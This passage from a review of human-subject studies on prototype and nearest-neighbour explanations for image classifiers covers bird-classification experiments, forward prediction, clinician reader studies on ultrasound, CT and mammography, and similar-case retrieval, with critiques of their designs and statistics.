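People can also reject a match because the software has marked the wrong region. The software places the rectangles by stretching the 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores over the picture, so that each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, and smoothing the transitions. ProtoTree first sets every cell except the best match to zero. Stretching the grid this way assumes that a cell's score comes from the block at the same position, but the network's layers mix information from a much wider area.

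Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. They removed the pixels that the stretched grid marked as most important, up to 2% of the picture, and measured how much of the similarity score remained. If the method had found the right pixels, the score should have fallen sharply. For ProtoTree's prototypes on CUB, the score kept 98% of its value on average, so the marked pixels had almost no effect on it.

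They then tried prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which traces the score backwards through the network's layers to the pixels. When they deleted the pixels PRP ranked highest, the average fell to about 77%.

CUB includes an outline of the bird in every photograph, so the team could also count how often the marked region fell on the background. They counted a region as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird.

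| Model on CUB | Prototypes on background, stretched grid | Prototypes on background, PRP | Regions of new pictures on background, stretched grid | Regions of new pictures on background, PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50) | 35.4% | 0.5% | 51.9% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50) | 2.0% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| ProtoPNet (VGG19) | 15.4% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 16.6% |

ProtoTree's standard display thus made it look as if more than a third of its prototypes relied on the background, but only one did. ProtoPNet's figures changed much less, probably because its pictures were cropped to the bird, which left little background. The rest of ProtoPNet's background matches seem to be real, and their number depends on the underlying network.

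These results cast doubt on examples like the green leaf that seemed to separate catbirds from terns in a ProtoTree. The node may have relied on the leaf, but a user can't tell that from the rectangle. The results also suggest another explanation for HIVE's correlation of 0.06. HIVE used the standard rectangles, so if its tree had errors of this size, participants were often comparing regions that the model had not compared.

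Davoodi and colleagues drew outlines instead of rectangles, but this solves only part of the problem, because the outlines follow the model's heatmap and are misplaced whenever it is. Some of the matches that people rejected may therefore have been better than they looked. Misplacement is unlikely to explain most of the rejections, though, because ProtoPNet's regions rarely missed the bird on cropped pictures, and people still rejected about 60% of its matches across the three datasets.

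Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, go further and argue that most of these models do not compare parts at all. In most of the networks they reviewed, every cell of the grid depends on every pixel. Even in VGG19, the most local network, a cell depends on about 70% of the pixels on average. A rectangle around a beak therefore leaves out other pixels that may have influenced the result. They add that smoothing makes the heatmap look detailed, which leads non-experts to believe the software has estimated the importance of each pixel.

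Xu-Darme and colleagues' deletion tests suggest that the problem is smaller in practice, because most of a cell's score usually comes from a small area even though the cell can depend on the whole picture. With PRP, deleting less than 2% of the pixels removed over four fifths of the similarity score for ProtoPNet's prototypes with ResNet-50, and deleting about 7% did the same for ProtoTree's. Carmichael and colleagues think such estimates cannot be verified. Their model, PixPNet, limits the area that each cell can depend on, so the marked region is correct by design.

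Neither correction guarantees that people will see a likeness. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues applied PRP to ProtoPNet, PRP sensibly highlighted the edges of a western grebe's upper body. But for a red-breasted merganser it highlighted the beak, although the prototype showed the back of the head. A more accurate display may just reveal that the model has matched two different things.

### Repairing prototypes with users

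In their survey, Elhadri and colleagues describe the gap between human and model judgments of similarity as unresolved. They discuss two ways to repair prototypes using human feedback. In one, people inspect the prototypes and remove those that rely on irrelevant features. In the other, a second model learns people's preferences and uses them to select and retrain prototypes. Both work poorly when a prototype mixes several concepts, because people can't say whether it is good or bad.

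In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) address these mixed prototypes with YoursProtoP, a method that builds on PIP-Net. If some of a prototype's ten patches show a bird's head and others a wing, the user labels them "Concept A", "Concept B" or "Something Else". The software then copies the prototype and trains one version to respond to the heads and the other to the wings. It also trains the weights that link the two versions to the classes, but keeps the rest of the network fixed.

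Michalski and colleagues recruited 54 people through Prolific, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. Participants judged whether a prototype was inconsistent and, if they thought so, labelled its patches. They then saw the two new prototypes and said whether these were more consistent.

| | Birds (CUB) | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes judged inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Split prototypes judged more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
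| Agreement between users on the labels | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Agreement between users and the software | 92% | 78% | 54% |

The software chose the ten prototypes per dataset that looked most inconsistent, so the first row shows that it was good at finding bad prototypes, not that nine in ten bird prototypes are mixed. The second row probably overstates how well the method works, because participants were judging the result of their own work and no group saw prototypes that the software had split at random. On pets, users agreed on only half of the labels, perhaps because some prototypes mixed more than two concepts.

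An automatic check on CUB avoids having people rate their own work. It measures purity, the share of a prototype's patches that show the same body part. When the software split ten prototypes without users, their purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and the model's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Michalski and colleagues list much lower purities for ProtoPNet (0.44) and ProtoTree (0.13), although misplaced regions probably lower both scores. In tests on artificial birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew, so repairing a whole model this way may reduce its accuracy.

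Part of the disagreement between people and models may come from how the prototypes are trained, which is easier to change than the feature space. The software looked for mixed prototypes by checking whether a prototype's patches formed separate clusters in the network's feature space, and on birds its clusters matched the users' labels 92% of the time. In these cases, the network already represented heads and wings differently, but a single prototype had lumped them together.

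*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training patches with generated images that strongly activate one feature of an already trained classifier, so it needs no access to the training data. In an online questionnaire, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the generated prototypes looked like the input, whether they could see the prototypes' features in it, and whether the prototypes in a row belonged together. These are the right questions for testing whether people and the model agree on what looks similar, but the paper doesn't report the results of these ratings or how many people took part. It gives only how often participants chose the right explanation and which method they preferred.

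## Predicting the model's output from its explanation

People who don't see the likeness behind a prediction may still learn to guess which label the model will give. This skill, called forward prediction, is different from checking whether the label is correct. Someone who sees the five nearest Caspian terns beside the elegant tern may correctly predict that the model will answer "Caspian tern" without realizing that this is wrong. A bird expert might name the bird at once but fail to foresee the model's mistake.

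To foresee a model's mistake, a person needs to know both what the model will answer and what the picture shows. Lay people can rarely identify the bird species in CUB images, so their predictions of the model's output are weak evidence of whether they could catch its errors.

### Neighbours of a baseball picture

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, avoided this difficulty by using a classifier that only labels pictures as related to baseball or not. Nearly everyone can label such pictures themselves, so a person who expects the classifier's label to differ from their own is predicting a mistake.

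The classifier uses a network trained on ImageNet to turn each picture into 4,096 numbers. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, then makes the decision. The collection held 9,023 pictures. About half showed baseball, and most of the rest showed other sports. The team reduced the 4,096 numbers to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map, and took the four closest pictures on the map as neighbours. The random forest doesn't use the map, so the neighbours played no part in its decision. The neighbours could come from either class, whereas most of the displays for birds and dogs showed only the predicted category.

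The 149 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, each judged 60 pictures in three blocks of 20. For every picture, they gave their own label, predicted the classifier's label and rated their confidence, then saw the classifier's answer. In the first block, everyone saw only the picture. In the other two, one group also saw the four neighbours. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures in each block, so someone who labelled every picture correctly and always expected the classifier to agree would score 14 per block.

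| Correct predictions out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Neighbours shown from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

Seeing the neighbours helped people predict the classifier's output. The benefit was barely significant in the second block and clearly significant in the third, but the gap widened partly because the other group got worse. People who saw neighbours had a final score of 14.3, about the same as the 14 they would have got by assuming that the classifier was always right. The difference is only about one and a half standard errors, if the groups were of similar size.

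Participants seem to have treated the neighbours as votes. For each picture, Glasgow and colleagues compared the benefit of seeing the four neighbours with the share of them that belonged to the class the classifier chose. People with neighbours generally did better than the other group when most of the four matched the classifier's answer, and worse when few did. The paper describes this as an effect of the neighbours' similarity to the picture, but the comparison measures agreement in class, not visual likeness. The team had deliberately picked many pictures with neighbours from the other class, which gave a useful warning when the classifier was wrong but misled people when it was right.

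Participants' comments fit this account. Those who saw neighbours wrote more about the classifier and less about equipment and uniforms in the picture. Although they predicted more accurately than the other group, they were slightly less confident (4.75 compared with 4.89 on a seven-point scale).

The neighbours also made people's own labels less accurate. Participants who saw no neighbours labelled about 98% of the pictures correctly throughout. The group shown neighbours started at 98.9% but fell to 92.4% and 93.4% once the neighbours appeared. In this group, 73% labelled one picture correctly and only 56% labelled another correctly, compared with 99% of those who saw the latter picture alone. These two pictures account for only about a quarter of the group's mistakes, so the effect was fairly widespread.

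In the second block, people shown the neighbours made about half a correct prediction more of the classifier's output per 20 pictures, but gave about one fewer correct label of their own. Some participants may have misread the question and labelled the whole set of five pictures. But if the neighbours really changed what people saw, this is a serious problem for checking the classifier, because people can only catch its mistakes by judging the picture independently.

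### Ten prototypes with class numbers

In their third experiment, Davoodi and colleagues tested how well workers could predict a model's output from image parts. They used the five of their models that make the final decision by adding up prototype scores, which excluded ProtoTree. For each picture, workers saw the ten prototypes that responded most strongly, in order of strength, along with the regions they matched. Each prototype was shown with its class number and a relative confidence, which was 100% for the strongest and proportionally lower for the rest. Workers then named the class number they thought the model had chosen.

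| Model | Model's choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.01% |
| TesNet | 92.86% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 89.92% |
| SPARROW | 85.40% |
| ProtoPool | 48.77% |

ProtoPNet's score is far above the 54.5% from HIVE's four-option task, but workers could have reached it without looking at the pictures. For example, if six of the ten prototypes belong to class 14, three to class 37 and one to class 102, all with similar confidences, the model probably chose class 14. Counting prototypes by class largely repeats the model's last step, because ProtoPNet adds up the scores of each class's own prototypes. Workers were also encouraged to do this, since they were told to look at the class numbers and that the AI decides by how similar and how frequent the prototypes are.

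The results of the team's other experiments make it likely that workers did count. People found fewer than half of ProtoPNet's and TesNet's matches similar, yet workers predicted both models' choices more than 90% of the time, so they are unlikely to have relied on similarity. The experiment had no group that saw only the numbers and percentages, so it can't show how much the pictures contributed.

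The choice of pictures also made the task easier. The ten strongest prototypes don't always determine a model's decision, so Davoodi and colleagues kept only pictures for which the model reached the same decision with those ten alone. This sensibly avoids showing people a misleading summary, but it also means that the prototypes on the screen were always enough to produce the model's decision.

When cut to ten prototypes, ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet kept most of their decisions on CUB. ProtoPool kept only 12%, and only 39% even with 100 of its 202 prototypes. Its score on birds therefore covers only the small minority of decisions that are easiest to summarise. On the seven ImageNet categories, ProtoPool had 12 prototypes, so cutting them to ten removed very little, and a large share of its pictures may have come from these categories.

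ProtoPool's classes share prototypes, so the display listed three class numbers for each prototype. Having up to 30 numbers on the screen made counting much harder, which probably explains most of ProtoPool's low score. Davoodi and colleagues reasonably conclude that sharing makes the model's decisions harder to follow. The 12% is arguably stronger evidence of this than the 48.77%, because it shows that a list of ten prototypes could not explain most of the model's decisions on birds, however well people read it.

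The experiment also shows that predicting a model's output is different from checking whether it is correct. The team included both right and wrong decisions, and trained most of the models only until they labelled at least 70% of bird and car pictures correctly. ProtoPNet's 96.01% therefore almost certainly includes wrong labels that workers predicted. Because the classes were identified only by numbers, workers had little chance of noticing the errors.

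### Choosing between the model's top two classes

*This Looks Like Those* tested ProtoPNet without those clues by having participants choose between the model's top two species. Their accuracy with ProtoPNet was 51.5%, not reliably better than guessing. Accuracy was significantly higher with ProtoConcepts, which shows several patches per prototype (62.1%, p = 0.003).

Participants predicted the output of the same kind of model almost perfectly in one study and at close to chance in the other. This is most likely because workers in the first study could add up numbers, while participants in the second had to judge which regions looked more alike. The tasks also differ in other ways, and two close candidates are hard to tell apart.

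*This Looks Like Those* is not entirely clear about what participants had to do. According to the main text, they chose the class that the model was predicting, but according to the caption of the sample questions, they picked the *correct* class. These answers differ only when the model is wrong. The study used ten randomly selected test pictures, and its ProtoPNet and ProtoConcepts models label roughly 80% of CUB pictures correctly, so they probably mislabelled about two of the ten. Forward prediction is the more likely task because the main text describes the procedure in more detail.

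Ten pictures are also very few. The significance tests account for variation among the 49 people in each group, but not for the choice of pictures. If ProtoConcepts gave a clear explanation for one picture, so that 90% of people got it right instead of 50%, this alone would raise its average by four percentage points. Showing several patches plausibly helps, but the study doesn't establish how much it would help on other birds.

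Later papers used the task to test new models. Jacek Tabor of Jagiellonian University co-authored all four discussed here (*LucidPPN*, *InfoDisent*, *EPIC* and *ProDG*), so they are not independent replications. A team that tests its own method also chooses the method to compare it with and designs both displays.

In *LucidPPN*, Pach and colleagues found that people predicted their model's choices better than PIP-Net's, but the two groups did not get the same amount of information. LucidPPN's users always saw four prototypes per species. PIP-Net's users saw between one and four, about three on average, because PIP-Net assigns different numbers of prototypes to different species. This could explain part of LucidPPN's better result. The study also did not use the most accurate version of LucidPPN. The paper's main accuracy figures come from a version with 12 parts per species, whose explanations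 would have been much longer.

In *InfoDisent*, Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024) extended the task to ImageNet. Their method takes a trained network and remixes the numbers in each cell of its final grid so that each number responds to one visual feature. The user sees the five training images in which that feature is strongest. The on-screen question clearly asked which species the model had predicted. The team recruited 60 people per dataset through Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks, and each answered 20 questions about randomly chosen pictures. People chose the model's class 64.7% of the time on CUB and 59.3% on ImageNet.

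Surprisingly, participants did worse on ImageNet, where they knew most of the categories, possibly because classes share InfoDisent's features, so an explanation can contain pictures of other things. In one example, the model recognises an agaric, a kind of mushroom, partly by a strawberry-like texture. Knowing what a mushroom looks like helps little if the explanation shows strawberries.

In *EPIC*, Borycki and colleagues used a similar remixing that left the network's predictions unchanged, and tested it in the same way. People chose the model's class 55.0% of the time on CUB and 56.8% on ImageNet, both significantly above 50% but lower than InfoDisent's scores. Explanations from a method that keeps the original network intact may therefore be harder to read, although the two studies used different pictures and models.

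In *ProDG*, Borycki and colleagues report the highest score, 73% on ImageNet for their generated prototypes. The paper lists this beside 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, but its task was easier. Participants saw one explanation based on the classes that the model favoured most and one based on random classes, and picked the one that better matched the picture. If the picture shows a tortoise, the random alternative might show a teapot, so participants can choose correctly without knowing anything about the model. The sample also seems to have been small, since the reported p-value fits roughly 60 to 75 answers, or 20 to 25 people judging three ImageNet pictures each. Accuracy was lower on birds, where a random alternative is still a bird.

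### Predicting and checking with the same explanations

The InfoDisent and EPIC teams also ran the accept-or-reject task, which makes it possible to compare prediction and checking for the same explanations.

| Explanation and dataset | Model's class chosen (two options) | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoDisent, CUB | 64.7% | 80.7% | 57.3% | 23.4 |
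| InfoDisent, ImageNet | 59.3% | 60.2% | 44.7% | 15.5 |
| EPIC, ImageNet | 56.8% | 63.7% | 55.3% | 8.4 |
| EPIC, CUB | 55.0% | 61.1% | 70.6% | −9.5 |

The order is the same on both measures, so explanations that help people predict the model may also help them check it, but four results from two related teams are too few to be sure. Predicting the model slightly better than chance doesn't guarantee any ability to check it, since with EPIC on CUB, people accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones. Borycki and colleagues don't report how many of the predictions were wrong. If about a fifth were, as one would expect from randomly drawn pictures, the negative index is between two and three standard errors below zero.

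In the prediction task, people compare two explanations, so they may choose a weak match if the other looks worse. In the accept-or-reject task, they see only one explanation, and it often looks good enough even when the model has confused two similar birds.

Even InfoDisent's users, who did best on both tasks with birds, did not check predictions well enough to improve on the model in ordinary use. The counts of their answers imply that about 76% of the bird predictions they judged were right, but they made the correct decision on only about 72%. They would have done better by accepting every prediction.

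## Reader studies with clinicians

Most participants in the experiments so far were lay people who could not name the birds in the pictures. Clinicians know much more about what their images show, which could help them spot misleading explanations. Reader studies test whether it does by having clinicians interpret medical images with and without a model.

### Estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, adapted ProtoPNet to estimate gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Ten clinicians in the United Kingdom took part, of whom nine were sonographers and one was a doctor training in obstetrics. Each went through 65 images three times, at least 24 hours apart, first without the model, then with its prediction, and finally with both the prediction and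 its explanation.

The model divides the period from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 ranges, most about two weeks wide, and predicts one range. An ordinary ProtoPNet ties each prototype to one class, but Nicolson and colleagues dropped this rule because neighbouring age ranges share many features. They also removed weak links between prototypes and classes, so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, up from 42%. The explanation showed regions of training images beside the regions they matched, with boxes and heatmaps.

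| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates inside the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

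The predictions cut the mean error by a third (p = 0.008). The explanations cut it by another 1.4 days, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6).

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their unaided estimate towards the model's:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

A sonographer who first estimates 30 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 26 and settles on 27 has moved three quarters of the way to the model's estimate, which is a weight of 0.75. On average, participants moved about two thirds of the way, and the explanations did not reliably change this fraction (p = 0.58).

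Individual results varied widely around the averages. From the second stage to the third, the ten participants' errors changed by −7.1, −7.1, −5.9, −2.8, −1.1, −0.2, +0.4, +1.2, +4.4 and +4.6 days. People who found the explanations helpful tended to improve (r = −0.74, p = 0.014). Nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the participants beforehand, such as age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit.

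Nicolson and colleagues expected explanations to raise trust, and greater trust to raise reliance and accuracy. But trust in the algorithm fell slightly, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10, though neither change was significant. Participants also ended the study less comfortable with using such software in their own practice (3.50, down from 4.30 at the start, p = 0.046). Only their confidence in their own estimates improved, by 0.06 points on a five-point scale. This increase was statistically significant (p = 0.014) but tiny, and people may feel surer because they are seeing the same images for the third time.

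One participant could not understand why some explanations came from fetuses of a completely different age. This probably happened because age ranges could share prototypes. Shared prototypes also made ProtoTree and ProtoPool hard for lay people to follow.

### Relying on the model when it is better

Nicolson and colleagues judge reliance by comparing the model's age estimate with the person's unaided estimate, because age estimates differ in how close they are and can't simply be marked right or wrong. Reliance is appropriate if the person moves towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the true age than their own, and does not move towards it otherwise. Failing to move towards a better estimate is under-reliance, and moving towards a worse one is over-reliance.

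Suppose a sonographer estimates a gestational age of 30 weeks, the model predicts 26, and the true age is 25. Revising the estimate to 27 is appropriate reliance, and staying at 30 is under-reliance. If the true age is 29, the same revision is over-reliance.

By this measure, participants behaved appropriately for 65.8% of the images with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, but the difference was again not reliable (p = 0.3). In the third stage, participants ignored good advice on roughly a fifth of the images (under-reliance) and followed bad advice on roughly a tenth (over-reliance). By contrast, the lay people who saw a classifier's nearest neighbours accepted most of its mistakes.

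The definition of appropriate reliance works well for large disagreements but poorly for small ones. About a third of the unaided estimates were inside the model's range. A sonographer whose estimate is one day from the model's, and who doesn't change it, counts as under-relying if the model's estimate is slightly closer to the truth. Nicolson and colleagues excluded cases where the two estimates differed by less than a week when they calculated the weight of advice, but not when they calculated appropriate reliance.

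People can also score highly without good judgement. If a model beats a person's unaided estimate on 80% of the images, that person can score 80% by always copying the model. To show that people can tell good advice from bad, researchers would need to compare their scores with what they would get by always copying the model, much as accuracy in an accept-or-reject task needs to be compared with the accuracy of accepting everything.

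### Practice, copying and chance

Every participant saw the explanations last, after two rounds with the same images, so an improvement in the third stage could come from the explanations, from practice or from getting used to the model. A second group that repeated the prediction-only stage would have separated these possibilities and shown how much a person's error varies between identical sessions. Without such a group, it is unclear whether the explanations caused the four people who got worse to do so, although the link with self-rated helpfulness suggests that some of the variation was not random.

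The model's accuracy makes the results harder to interpret. Its average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better by copying it than they did with all the help they were given. Anything that made them copy it more would have reduced their error, whether or not they understood the explanation. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, and that person's error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement dropped from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. The second participant reported losing interest in the model's predictions after seeing its explanations.

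One exception was a participant who improved by 7.1 days despite agreeing with the model on only 29% of the images in the second stage and 37% in the third. This person wrote that the algorithm showed where to look, though it was sometimes completely off. An explanation that directs attention to a useful part of the image could help someone who does not adopt the prediction, but one person is not enough to establish this.

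The deference is understandable because the task was unfamiliar. Sonographers normally take measurements such as head circumference and compare them with a growth chart. They are not trained to judge age by eye, and Nicolson and colleagues note that nobody is an expert at it.

Nicolson and colleagues also used a test for independent samples to compare the mean errors, which treats the ten people in one stage and the ten in the next as different people, although they were the same ten. A paired test, which uses each person's own change, is usually more sensitive. On the ten changes listed above, it gives a p-value of about 0.35 instead of 0.6, which doesn't change the conclusion. The 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a deterioration of about 1.7. With so few people and such varied responses, the study could reliably have detected only an average benefit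 of more than four days, so it doesn't show that the explanations were useless.

### Whole nodules as prototypes

Radiologists judge lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that may be cancerous, by established criteria such as roundness, sharpness of the margin and whether spikes radiate from the nodule. Proto-Caps is a classifier built around these attributes. For each attribute, it finds the stored training nodule closest to the new one on that attribute and copies its rating, such as 4 out of 5 for roundness. It then combines the feature vectors of the chosen nodules to predict malignancy on a five-point scale.

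Like nearest neighbours, these prototypes show whole nodules, but the model selects each one for a single named attribute. Users therefore know which attribute is supposed to make two nodules alike. Nearest neighbours and ProtoPNet's patches don't provide this information.

*Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information*, the 2023 paper that introduced Proto-Caps, used example cases to argue that the prototypes can help detect wrong classifications. If the model classifies an elongated nodule as round and shows a round prototype, a radiologist should notice the mismatch.

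In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists from the University Hospital of Ulm to each judge the malignancy of 36 nodules. Four were senior radiologists with more than nine years of experience, and two were assistant physicians with three years or less. For 12 nodules they saw only the model's malignancy prediction, for another 12 they also saw its attribute scores, and for the last 12 they saw the scores and the prototypes. Half of the predictions in each set were wrong.

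The radiologists were most accurate with both scores and prototypes when the model was right, but when it was wrong, they were less accurate with both than with the prediction alone. Scores without prototypes made little difference to their accuracy on wrong predictions, so adding the prototypes seems to have caused the drop. The radiologists also tended to be more confident in wrong predictions when they saw more explanation.

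Gallée and colleagues published the accuracies only as box plots, without exact values or significance tests. Each radiologist judged only six correct and six incorrect predictions per display, so a single answer changes that person's accuracy on either set by 17 percentage points. Together, the six radiologists made 36 judgements of correct predictions and 36 of incorrect ones for each display. If about 70% of their judgements were right, the difference in accuracy between two displays on either set would have a standard error of around 11 points.

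The comparison also depends on which nodules appeared with each display. Gallée and colleagues divided the 36 nodules among the three displays and do not mention changing the assignment from one radiologist to the next. If every radiologist saw the same nodules with prototypes, those nodules may just have been easier than the others when the model was right and harder when it was wrong.

The radiologists also saw only a single slice with fixed contrast and no patient history, whereas they normally scroll through a three-dimensional scan and adjust the display. Gallée and colleagues suggest that these limits made them less confident and easier to persuade.

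Even if the effect is real, its importance depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose prototypes raise radiologists' accuracy by 10 points when the model's prediction is right and lower it by 10 when it is wrong. In the study, half the predictions were right and half were wrong, so the two effects would cancel out. Proto-Caps is right about 93% of the time, counting any rating within one point of the truth, so in ordinary use average accuracy would rise by 8.6 points (0.93 × 10 − 0.07 × 10). But radiologists would be less accurate on the nodules the model gets wrong, where they are supposed to catch its mistakes.

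In the later paper *Proto-Caps*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2025) suggest using the model mainly during development and testing. In clinical practice, it would only give a warning when its output suggests that a radiologist has missed a cancer. They also report that the correctness of the attribute ratings predicts with 94.1% accuracy whether the malignancy rating is correct, and they call this a strong relationship. But the malignancy rating is correct for 93.1% of nodules, so always guessing "correct" would do almost as well, unless the team balanced the cases first. The explanations may therefore be less useful for spotting mistakes than the example cases suggest.

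### Feedback from two radiologists

In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues (2025) trained ProtoPNet to tell benign from cancerous lesions in breast tomosynthesis, a kind of mammography that combines X-rays from several angles. Two radiologists scored its prototypes, its matches between lesions and prototypes, and its classifications from 1 to 5. The benign prototypes averaged 3.4 for clinical relevance and the malignant ones 1.9. One radiologist found none of the five malignant prototypes acceptable. Agreement with 22 matches averaged 2.85, and trust in 22 classifications averaged 2.55.

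Two radiologists can identify a bad prototype, so it is useful that they found the cancer prototypes were the ones that made little sense. But two are too few to show how radiologists in general would respond, and these two often differed. One gave 13 of the 22 classifications a trust score of at least 3, while the other gave only 7 a score that high. Low trust may have been sensible, since the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cancerous and on benign lesions) was 70%. The published averages do not show whether the radiologists trusted the model's right answers more than its wrong ones, which matters for catching errors.

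Radiologists seem more willing to accept similarities between whole scans. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, software retrieved the five most similar chest CTs for each of 50 scans, and two radiologists rated how similar they were. They gave 64.8% of the retrieved scans a 4 or 5, and the average rating was 3.8. The gap between 3.8 and 2.85 is only suggestive because the organs, diseases and software differ, but it is consistent with lay people's difficulty in seeing why ProtoPNet matched two image parts.

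### The review of 51 clinician studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Heatmaps and similar methods appeared in 37 of the studies and example-based explanations in 11. The reviewers conclude that the example-based explanations had the most consistently positive results.

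The review rated risk of bias with a general quality checklist, then adjusted the rating for the number of clinicians. Studies with fewer than 10 are at high risk, those with 10 to 19 are at moderate risk, and those with 20 or more need no adjustment. By this rule, the Proto-Caps and tomosynthesis studies are at high risk, and the study by Nicolson and colleagues, with ten participants, is at moderate risk. The Nicolson study appeared three days before the review's search ended and is not among the 51 included.

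Ud Din and colleagues admit that the thresholds, though a reasonable guard against relying on a few people's opinions, are somewhat arbitrary. They also don't account for the number of images, the order of conditions or whether the participants suit the question. For instance, the study that the review treats as its strongest evidence for examples, Mertes and colleagues (2022), earned a low-risk rating because it randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation, but the participants were not medical experts.

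In addition, their explanations were counterfactuals rather than training images. Counterfactuals are artificial versions of the input, altered by software just enough to change the model's prediction. People trusted these more and found them more satisfying than two kinds of heatmap. This is good evidence for counterfactuals among lay people, but we can learn little from it about showing clinicians similar cases.

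The review's grouping makes example-based explanations look better in another way. Its table of methods lists the Proto-Caps study under example-based explanations, as a form of ProtoPNet, but its text discusses the study's unfavourable result, higher confidence in wrong predictions, among the failings of heatmap-type methods. Counting the study with the other example-based ones makes the results less consistent.

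The most relevant study in the review is *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024). For a question with two possible answers, its software shows similar past cases for each answer and leaves the choice to the clinician, rather than recommending a diagnosis and justifying it. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the 16 readers' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists benefited most clearly.

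The gain was modest, at two extra correct diagnoses per hundred, and the study is at moderate risk because it had only 16 readers. But clinicians saw the alternative diagnosis, much as lay people judging birds saw rival species.

Ud Din and colleagues add that such designs can reduce overreliance. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested safety in this sense, and two had positive results, both from Cabitza's group. One of these, with ten clinicians, presented arguments for and against a diagnosis.

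The review also covers a study by Jin and colleagues (2024), in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first unaided, then with a prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not significant. As in Nicolson's study, the explanation added little beyond the prediction, though Jin's group was larger and made up of specialists.

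### Searching for similar cases

Radiologists and dermatologists can also use software that searches an archive for similar images without making a prediction. These retrieval systems show much the same thing as a nearest-neighbour explanation, but the cases serve as advice instead of justifying a prediction. The cases can have several different diagnoses, so the clinician sees alternatives. The review leaves out the retrieval studies below, perhaps because its search was for work on "explainable" AI.

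In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, nine readers diagnosed skin lesions, first without retrieved images and then with them. Their average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%, and every reader improved. This is one of the largest gains in any of these studies, but the readers may have achieved it mainly by choosing the most common diagnosis among the six retrieved images. That diagnosis was correct 89% of the time, so a reader who could see the images' diagnoses and always chose the most common one would have beaten the group's average without looking at the lesion.

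Two readers did better than the majority vote, so they probably overruled it at least sometimes when it was wrong. They were also the two best readers without help, which suggests that similar cases are most useful to people who can already judge them. However, each reader saw a different set of images, and with nine readers the study counts as high risk under the review's rule.

Retrieval for lung diseases has produced very different results:

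| Readers | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Students (Pogarell and colleagues) | 30% | 85.3% |
| Residents (Pogarell and colleagues) | 60.7% | 93.3% |
| Residents (Haubold and colleagues) | 18.4% | 33.6% |
| Radiologists in training (2025 study) | 35.7% | 53.6% |

The last row comes from *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, which also cites the other figures. The 18-point gain in that row was not significant (p = 0.302). The percentages are consistent with 10 correct answers out of 28 without retrieval and 15 with it. A paired test would give this p-value if ten answers changed from wrong to right with retrieval and five changed from right to wrong.

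The studies also differ in their baseline. In the session without retrieval, Haubold's readers could not consult any other source, but the readers in the 2025 study could. Comparing retrieval with no help at all measures the value of having some reference material, which a textbook might also provide. *Mind the gap*, a review of image retrieval in radiology, points out that radiologists who are unsure already consult textbooks, websites and colleagues. It adds that a retrieved case needs a confirmed diagnosis, for example from a tissue sample, because even a very similar image can mislead if its diagnosis is unreliable.

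## Interviews, preferences and self-ratings

In the fetal-age study by Nicolson and colleagues, clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve with them. Opinions don't always predict whether explanations help, so researchers still need experiments. Several teams have asked people which explanations they like, and some also gave the same people a task.

### Bird watchers and mock-up explanations

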